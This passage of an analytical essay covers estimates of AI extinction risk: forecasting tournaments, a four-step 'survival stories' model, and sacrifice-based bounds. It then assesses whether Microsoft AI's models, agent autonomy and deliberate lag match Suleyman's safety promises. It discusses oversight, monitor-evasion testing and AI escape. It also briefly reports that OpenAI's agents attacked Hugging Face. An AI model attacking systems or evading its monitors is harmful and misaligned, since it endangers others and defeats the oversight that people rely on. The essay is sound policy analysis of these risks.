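The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter of them saying 0.25% or less and another quarter saying 12% or more.

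Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because no result would soon prove them wrong. The participants also differed from the start. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a commenter quotes the full report as saying that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common.

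Another comment there describes a separate survey of the public, in which people's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of a million when the researchers asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably smaller among experts and superforecasters. That seems likely, though a much smaller effect could still account for an eightfold disagreement.

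By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions checked, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

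The superforecasters' low figure looks out of date. During the tournament, the 78 superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey gave a median of 0.225% for extinction by 2100. In the survey, their median was 1% on the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070. AGI seems much closer now than it did in 2022, so many of the forecasters would probably now raise the tournament's 0.38%, which people still quote.

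### Multiplying the ways to survive

Philosophers have tried to build an estimate from smaller parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
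- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy humanity.

Humanity perishes only if all four stories fail. To calculate p(doom), one estimates the chance that each story fails, assuming the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies the four chances together. If each story has a 50% chance of coming true, p(doom) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. The table gives other examples from the paper, with the chance that each story comes true.

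| | Strong optimist | "Alignment fan" | "Cultural plateau fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| p(doom) | 0.01% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

At each step, the pessimist thinks failure is nine times as likely as the strong optimist does, so after four steps the pessimist's p(doom) is 6,561 times as high. Moderate disagreements about each step multiply into an enormous one about the total, which helps to explain why intelligent people give such different numbers.

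Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who puts the risk below 5% has to be very confident in the things that would prevent doom. For example, if they give the two plateaus an 80% chance of saving humanity, they must also be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if the plateaus failed.

But their 5% is not comparable with Hubinger's 10%, because it covers a few thousand years rather than ten and counts near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as well as extinction. The estimate also depends on how many stories one thinks of. A fifth story with a 50% chance would lower the 6.25% to about 3.1%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, also estimates the risk in steps and arrives at 1.6%, but warns that an average is misleading when the uncertainty about the steps spans several orders of magnitude.

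Since people have to guess the inputs, the product is a guess too. But the method is useful even to someone who never does the multiplication, because they have to say which of four outcomes they are counting on: that science stalls, governments agree on a ban, alignment works, or oversight holds. Someone who doubts all four but still dismisses the danger needs to explain why.

### What people gain by stating a number

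When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that people interpret the same number in very different ways. The example is at least as good an argument for giving numbers, because if Khan had only said that she was optimistic, nobody would have known that she put the chance of doom at 15%.

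Experts who avoid numbers can avoid being proved wrong. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found many experts extremely vague, predicting that a country "may soon" face a crisis without defining the crisis or setting a deadline. Tetlock's remedy was to define the event, set a date and wait. Harford notes that waiting works less well when the prediction is that everyone will die. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already acknowledged that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow.

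Forecasts that can be checked partly solve this problem. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Molly Hickman argues that probabilities make it possible to see who consistently predicts AI progress well. The Forecasting Research Institute now also has AI models forecast a range of disasters, the smallest of which, Harford reports, would kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds. Forecasters can learn whether they were right about disasters of this size, and may learn something about larger ones. The models put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

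Numbers are also easier to revise in public. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the tournament's research director compares such forecasts to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. A change in the answers can be informative even when a single answer isn't. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, put his p(doom) above 80% and said it had been about 20% two years before. An interviewer can ask him why it rose. Somebody who was "concerned" in both years might have changed their mind just as much without anyone noticing.

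A probability still needs an explanation. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but neglected to ask whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would not have stopped the company from making the wrong machines. Similarly, two people who both put the probability of doom at 10% may need completely different policies if one fears engineered viruses and the other fears an AI system that escapes from a laboratory.

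### What a sacrifice implies

People who never state a probability may still act as though they had one. Suppose that giving up a capability means losing 10 units of value and a catastrophe would mean losing 1,000. If giving up the capability lowers the probability of catastrophe by *d*, it prevents an expected loss of 1,000 × *d*, so it is worthwhile in expected value only if *d* is greater than 0.01, or one percentage point.

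A risk can't fall by more than one percentage point unless it starts above 1%, so anybody who makes this sacrifice because of its expected value must believe the risk is above 1%. Most sacrifices remove only part of a risk. If this one removes half, they must believe the risk is above 2%, and if it removes a tenth, above 10%, which is where Hubinger's estimate starts. By this reasoning, a company that really gave up generality, autonomy or capability, as Microsoft says it is willing to do, would be revealing something about its p(doom).

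A company that won't state its estimate still has to decide whether to make the sacrifice, so the calculation applies to it too. If it could make the sacrifice and doesn't, it is acting as though the sacrifice would lower the risk by less than one point.

This doesn't require a precise estimate. In 2023 an interviewer guessed that his own p(doom) was more than 10% and less than 90%, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike said he would probably give the same range. Although that range is very wide, even its low end would justify any sacrifice in this example that removed more than a tenth of the risk. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book similarly argues that a 5% chance of killing everyone would be more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field, so people who argue over 10% or 20% have missed the point.

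The lower bound is only as reliable as the cost estimates behind it, though, and those are easy to change. If the capability's absence also attracts cautious customers worth 8 units, the net sacrifice is 2 units, and the bound falls from 1% to 0.2%. If the sacrifice is still 10 units but a catastrophe would cost 10 million units instead of 1,000, the bound is one in a million, and almost nobody would deny that the risk is higher.

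A person's efforts to prevent extinction may reveal little about their p(doom), because extinction is so bad that even a small reduction in its probability matters. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) points out that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. Gowers, a mathematician, agreed to advise an AI safety institute partly for this reason, although he doesn't know how worried he ought to be.

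Narayanan and Kapoor compare the most extreme reasoning of this kind to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, any nonzero probability of it justifies almost any sacrifice. The obvious protection against this reasoning is to ask how likely the danger is.

### Precaution and duty

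All of this assumes that whoever makes the sacrifice is trying to maximize expected value, but people often have other reasons. An engineer who can't work out whether a bridge will hold does not open it to traffic. She can decide this without estimating the chance of collapse, because her job is to show that the bridge is safe. A laboratory could likewise believe that it has no right to expose billions of people to a danger they never agreed to and nobody can measure. It would then give up the capability out of duty, and it would be a mistake to infer a p(doom) from its decision.

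Precaution is a similar reason. When nobody can estimate the odds and the worst outcome is irreversible, it may be wise to avoid that outcome first and argue about the odds later. Geoffrey Irving came close to this view in an October 2026 essay for *TIME*, as summarized by *Media Monitor* (2026). He expects the basic disagreements about AI safety to last until it is too late to change course, so people have to act without settling them. He also put the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision. His argument for acting early does not depend on that figure.

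Even precaution requires some estimate of likelihood. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, governments take almost no precautions against alien invasions, although an invasion might also be irreversible. Guarding against AI but not aliens requires judging that AI is the more credible threat, which is a rough comparison of probabilities. Precautions can also cause harm. If a laboratory holds back a system that would have found new drugs, some patients may die, so a rule to avoid irreversible harm counts against both releasing the system and holding it back.

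The patients are less of a problem for an argument from duty, because most people think it is worse to endanger others than to be slow in helping them. But that argument still needs a standard of safety. Every bridge has some chance of collapsing, and an engineer opens one when tests of the steel and experience with similar bridges show that the chance is low enough. Developers could estimate some chances in a similar way, for example by running a model 10,000 times and counting how often it evades its monitor. That would not give them a p(doom), and a test can miss what a more capable model would do outside the laboratory. But a developer who thinks p(doom) is meaningless could still publish the result, along with the failure rate at which it would stop.

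## Does Microsoft AI's conduct match the promise?

Suleyman may never state the odds of a catastrophe, but anyone can check what Microsoft has done since he announced its limits. His firm promises are too vague for the company to break easily. His aims are a better test, because people can compare "real restrictions on autonomy" and a preference for specialized systems with the models Microsoft AI has announced.

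### The contract that held Microsoft back

Until the autumn of 2025, Microsoft was under a stricter limit than any Suleyman has announced since. Its contract with OpenAI barred it from doing its own AGI research and, as Goldman and Kahn reported, capped the computation it could use to train a model. Suleyman told them that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes the ban more narrowly, as one on using OpenAI's research to develop AGI. The contract also let OpenAI's board alone declare that AGI had arrived, after which Microsoft risked losing access to OpenAI's later models while having none of its own to sell instead.

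The revised agreement of October 2025 ended the ban, but if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone has declared it, the models must stay within certain computing thresholds. OpenAI described these thresholds as significantly larger than the systems that trained the leading models of the time. Suleyman had his superintelligence team within weeks. *Microsoft gains AGI independence under new deal with OpenAI* (Çelebi, 2025) reports him saying that Microsoft now had to "train frontier models of all scales" with its own data and computers.

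OpenAI presumably wanted the old cap for business reasons, not to protect humanity. The cap also did little for safety, since it restrained Microsoft but left OpenAI free to build larger models. But both companies had agreed on a number in advance, and OpenAI had every reason to enforce it. Suleyman's limits contain no number, and no outsider can enforce them. The cap was the firmest limit his laboratory ever had, and he was glad to lose it, which is a little awkward for someone who has written a book about the need for limits on technology.

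### What Microsoft AI has built

In June 2026, Suleyman announced seven models in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026). Microsoft AI announced a large foundation model in October and launched seven more models in November. *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) lists some of the November models. The table shows the main models.

| Announced | Model | Purpose | Specialized? |
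|---|---|---|---|
| June | MAI-Thinking-1 | Reasoning, mathematics and programming | No |
| June | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Programming | Partly |
| June | MAI-Image-2.5 and a Flash version | Making and editing images | Yes |
| June | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Turning speech into text | Yes |
| June | MAI-Voice-2 and a Flash version | Turning text into speech | Yes |
| October | MAI-Base-2 | Foundation for other models | No |
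| November | MAI Code 2 and a Flash version | Programming | Partly |
| November | MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Computer security | Yes |
| November | MAI Image 2.7 | Making images | Yes |
| November | MAI Realtime 1 | Spoken conversation | Partly |
| November | MAI Decision 1.1 | Decision-making | Unclear |

Most of the models fit the preference for specialized systems, but that preference matters for the most capable ones, and those are general. Nobody worries that a transcription model will escape human control, so Microsoft gives up nothing by keeping it specialized. systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)* calls MAI-Thinking-1 the company's "flagship general-purpose reasoning" model. In Microsoft AI's keynote transcript, *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the speaker also presents it as general, citing a 97% score on a mathematics competition and calling that test "the key measure of its general-purpose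 reasoning abilities".

The next general model will probably be much larger than MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), gives that model's size as about a trillion parameters, with 35 billion used at a time. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion and uses 80 billion at a time, according to a Chinese report on its announcement (凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026)).

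Suleyman could reply that Microsoft specializes these models afterwards. Its Frontier Tuning service lets customers have a model practice on their own work and reward it for good results. Microsoft says a version tuned for Excel matches OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and is up to ten times as efficient. A model that only edits spreadsheets is a good example of a limited domain. But, as with MAI-DxO, somebody still has to control the general model underneath. Developers can also now adjust the weights of MAI models themselves, and this retraining can weaken a model's safety training while it adds a skill, so somebody would have to repeat the safety tests on every tuned version.

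The health model that Microsoft is making with the Mayo Clinic fits the promise best. The clinic will own the model and use it first in its own hospitals, and Microsoft will offer it to other organizations only after validation. Even so, Suleyman wants it to excel at "the broadest scope of clinical reasoning", which is a very large domain.

#### Autonomy

Microsoft also wants its customers to run agents with little supervision. At the June conference it introduced Scout, an assistant that works in the background all day, arranging meetings and pointing out stalled decisions. In November, Microsoft AI offered customers a price at which they could "run agents 24-7 doing real engineering work" (*Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026). Suleyman has never said how much autonomy is too much, but an agent that works overnight has much more than the Copilot feature he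 once described, which asked permission before each action.

The safeguards are better than this suggests. According to *Build 2026*, from the news site The Decoder, each Scout agent has its own identity with narrow access rights and runs in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. A person must approve sensitive actions. Most of these safeguards work from outside the model, so they don't depend on its good behavior. The Decoder doubts that they will be enough, because earlier agents have repeatedly failed when handling external data.

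Low prices may also weaken human oversight of AI agents. Microsoft AI says MAI Code 2 delivers 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. A company that switched could run twenty agents for what it used to pay for one, but it probably wouldn't hire twenty times as many people to approve their actions.

Microsoft has done fairly well on openness. Suleyman promised to explain the work in public, and the company published detailed technical and safety reports with the June models. It also announced MAI-Base-2 soon after finishing the first stage of training, rather than waiting until it had a product to sell.

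### Two or three months behind, on purpose

At the *Fortune* conference in December 2026, Suleyman said that Microsoft was deliberately "two months behind, maybe three months behind the absolute frontier". Lichtenberg introduces the remark as an example of Suleyman's prioritizing safety, but his stated reason was that "the cost of being at the absolute frontier is very high", and he seems to have meant money.

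*不追求最前沿！微软AI负责人：落后顶尖模型三个月是刻意为之* (2026), a fuller account in Chinese from 财联社, gives sensible business reasons for staying behind the leading models, none of them about safety. Suleyman explained that it wasn't worth using huge amounts of computation on experiments to hold a technical lead, since training larger models was working. Customers could already get the most advanced models through Microsoft, which sells access to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nadella had said in November that three to six months behind was a very good place to be, because Microsoft could use its computers efficiently and still earn money from OpenAI's models.

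It is also doubtful how deliberate the lag is. In November 2025 Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that he wanted a team "focused on developing the absolute frontier", which he expected to take several years. In June 2026 he wrote that his laboratory's job was "to push the frontier". Three weeks before the December conference, Microsoft AI described its mission as building "the very best models in the world". A laboratory that could not begin this work until late 2025 would be behind whatever its intentions. It would be easier to believe the lag was a choice if Microsoft had finished a leading model and kept it in the laboratory for three months, but Suleyman described a decision to spend less on research.

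#### How large is the gap?

Outside evidence suggests that the gap was larger than three months in June. The Decoder judged from published benchmarks that MAI-Thinking-1 was roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model that had come out the previous December and was not the best in the world even then. Microsoft advertised its model's score of 53% on a difficult programming test, about the same as that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. Even by that comparison, the gap was about four months.

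It varies a lot by field. MAI-Image-2.5 came second on a public leaderboard where people vote between images, so Microsoft was almost at the front in image generation.

By autumn Microsoft may have caught up considerably. Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, reported that Suleyman told employees in October that MAI-Base-2 was better than OpenAI's equivalent, the model underlying GPT-5.6, and had needed only a quarter of the computation. The comparison measured how well the two models predict patterns in information after the first stage of training, but much of what a finished model can do comes from later stages. OpenAI also had a newer model by the following month, when Microsoft was comparing its programming model with GPT-6.1.

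In that comparison, MAI Code 2 reached 98% of GPT-6.1's coding quality at about 40% of the price. It is hard to convert that 2% gap into months, because closing it might take a year on a test where the best scores have nearly stopped rising, but a week on a new test. Microsoft made these comparisons itself, and they cover programming, one of its strongest subjects. A gap of two or three months is believable for code, but an outside tester would have to confirm it for general reasoning.

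#### How much safety does the lag buy?

In June Suleyman expected the computation used to train the leading models to grow a thousandfold in three years, or tenfold a year, compared with an average of about sixfold a year over the previous 15 years. At tenfold a year, computation grows by about 47% in two months and 78% in three. If Microsoft is two to three months behind the leaders, as he says, it would be training with between 56% and 68% of their computation. Suleyman thinks capability depends mainly on computation, so by his reasoning Microsoft would be building nearly the same systems as the leaders. If a leader trained a dangerous one in June, Microsoft could have its own by September.

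Even a short lag can be useful, because Microsoft could learn from its rivals' accidents if the trouble appears quickly, the rival discloses it and Microsoft can react in time. The last condition may be the hardest to meet. Microsoft spent five or six months drafting its code of conduct, about twice as long as the lag. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and a laboratory three months behind would have had equally capable agents by October, when the code was still a draft and Microsoft was not using it in training.

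The lag doesn't protect Microsoft's customers from the most advanced models, since they can buy them from Microsoft. Its effect on the leading companies is uncertain. They might feel less hurried with one fewer company competing for first place. But a competitor that sells almost the same quality a few months later for a twentieth of the price gives them a strong reason to keep advancing.

If Microsoft wanted the lag to make its models safer, it would vary the length according to how the leading models behaved. It might stay two months behind while they behaved well, and stop altogether after a serious escape until someone had explained the cause. A lag based on cost could shrink just as the models became dangerous, if computation became cheap at the same time.

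#### "The only thing that matters"

Suleyman also told the conference that future models would be "incredible planners" with "great judgment and taste", and that safety, alignment and containment were therefore "the only thing that matters". This is a reasonable view of the risk, because a system that plans better is harder to control. It is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's plans. He expects training runs to grow a thousandfold, and another Chinese report, 快科技's *AI竞赛还有这种打法！微软AI掌门人：我们就是故意落后的* (2026), confirms that Microsoft intends to train models on that scale. If control were the only thing that mattered, the size of the next training run would depend on how well people could control the previous model. He did not say that the increase would depend on this.

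Microsoft decides how large its own models will be, though he might rightly answer that the increase is a forecast about the whole industry, which Microsoft can't prevent. He could make the claim more convincing by publishing the share of his laboratory's staff and computation that goes to safety. *The Coming Wave* proposed legally requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety, which Microsoft could do voluntarily.

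### Disclosure and the safety pact

Suleyman's call for laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities to third parties came within days of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's plan for a slowdown. On Friday, September 11, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also hinted at a coming agreement among laboratories. Suleyman told Herrera that he and the other chief executives had discussed safety and the pace of development for years, but he would not say whether Microsoft would join any pact.

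His silence may mean very little, because companies seldom discuss agreements they are still negotiating. Antitrust law was also an obstacle. AI executives had warned that a coordinated slowdown might be illegal in the United States without the government's consent, because competitors who agree to slow down resemble a cartel agreeing to restrict supply. Consent seemed unlikely, because President Trump had called AI doomsday scenarios exaggerated the weekend before the interview.

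Disclosure is much easier because it doesn't require agreement with rivals. Microsoft could begin alone by giving its test results to an independent evaluator. Its published reports are a start, but Microsoft chose what went into them. Suleyman's proposal would mean letting an outsider see the results Microsoft would rather keep quiet, and ideally having that outsider run the tests.

Suleyman told employees that the comparison with OpenAI's models was private and confidential, and that it drew on technical information Microsoft has about them. So one company can already examine unpublished details of a rival's models when it has a business reason to. Microsoft is not the neutral third party he has in mind, but the practical obstacles to outside evaluation that he listed for Herrera seem less serious if two competitors have managed something similar.

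### A late entrant's interests

A critic can explain much of this without supposing that Suleyman cares about catastrophe. Microsoft entered the race late, with models that were not the best, and needed another reason for people to buy them. Goldman and Kahn called superintelligence "better marketing than science" for now, and saw the word "humanist" as a deliberate contrast with OpenAI and Meta. In September, the same week as the draft code, Suleyman warned that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). Microsoft charges less for its models than some competitors do for theirs, including Anthropic.

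The best evidence for this reading is that the word "control" changes meaning in Microsoft's advertising. In the June announcement, Suleyman wrote that "People – you – must always remain in control", which is the promise of humanist superintelligence. Elsewhere in the announcement, he describes a tuned model as "controlled by you", meaning that the customer owns the data and the resulting model. The keynote ends with a promise of "AI that you control on your terms". Owning a model benefits a business, but it has nothing to do with whether anyone could stop a superintelligence, since a customer could own all of a model's weights and still be unable to shut it down.

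The commercial reading also explains why Suleyman presents a cheaper research program as a deliberate choice, and why he favors disclosure, since a follower has fewer secrets to lose than the leader and more to learn if both disclose. It is a weaker explanation for the refusal to discuss a pact. A slowdown would help Microsoft's models catch up, so a purely self-interested follower might welcome one. However, Microsoft has invested in Anthropic, and its share of OpenAI may be worth more than $100 billion, so it would lose money if those companies slowed down. A critic could therefore attribute either answer to self-interest, which makes the refusal poor evidence for the commercial reading.

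Some of Suleyman's conduct doesn't fit the view that his warnings are marketing. He began warning about AI before he joined Microsoft, and telling customers that nobody knows how to guarantee control of a superintelligence is unlikely to help sell them one.

### Can only builders set the norms?

Suleyman has defended himself since 2023 by arguing that people who build a technology can shape it in ways that outside critics can't. This argument accounts for the published reports, the draft code and the restrictions on Scout, all of which other developers can copy. Nadella has made similar arguments. At the June conference he warned businesses against technology that "concentrates power, reduces human agency". The Stack contrasted his warning with the bombast of other leading laboratories.

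The word "only" goes too far. Illinois will require outside audits without building any models, and the British government's AI Security Institute has learned a great deal about models built by others. But builders have an advantage because they can show that a restriction is practical. A lawmaker who wants every office agent to have its own identity and narrow permissions can point to a product that already works this way, which makes it harder for a rival to call the rule impossible.

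This defense is harder to apply to what Microsoft hasn't done. Microsoft may have more influence over industry norms as a seller of other companies' models than as a builder of its own. It could refuse to host a new model until an independent evaluator had tested it, but the draft code exempts hosted models. The threat of refusal would be weaker than it once was, because the revised contract ended Microsoft's right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. But OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so neither company could easily end the relationship.

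So far, most of Microsoft's cautious choices have also been good for business. Staying behind saves money, corporate customers want agents with narrow permissions, and specialized models are cheaper to run. A sincere company and a cynical one might both have made these choices, so we can't use them to judge whether Microsoft is sincere. Much stronger evidence would be a choice that cost it money, such as delaying a profitable model for six months because it failed a shutdown test, or refusing to sell a partner's model after an incident like the one at Hugging Face.
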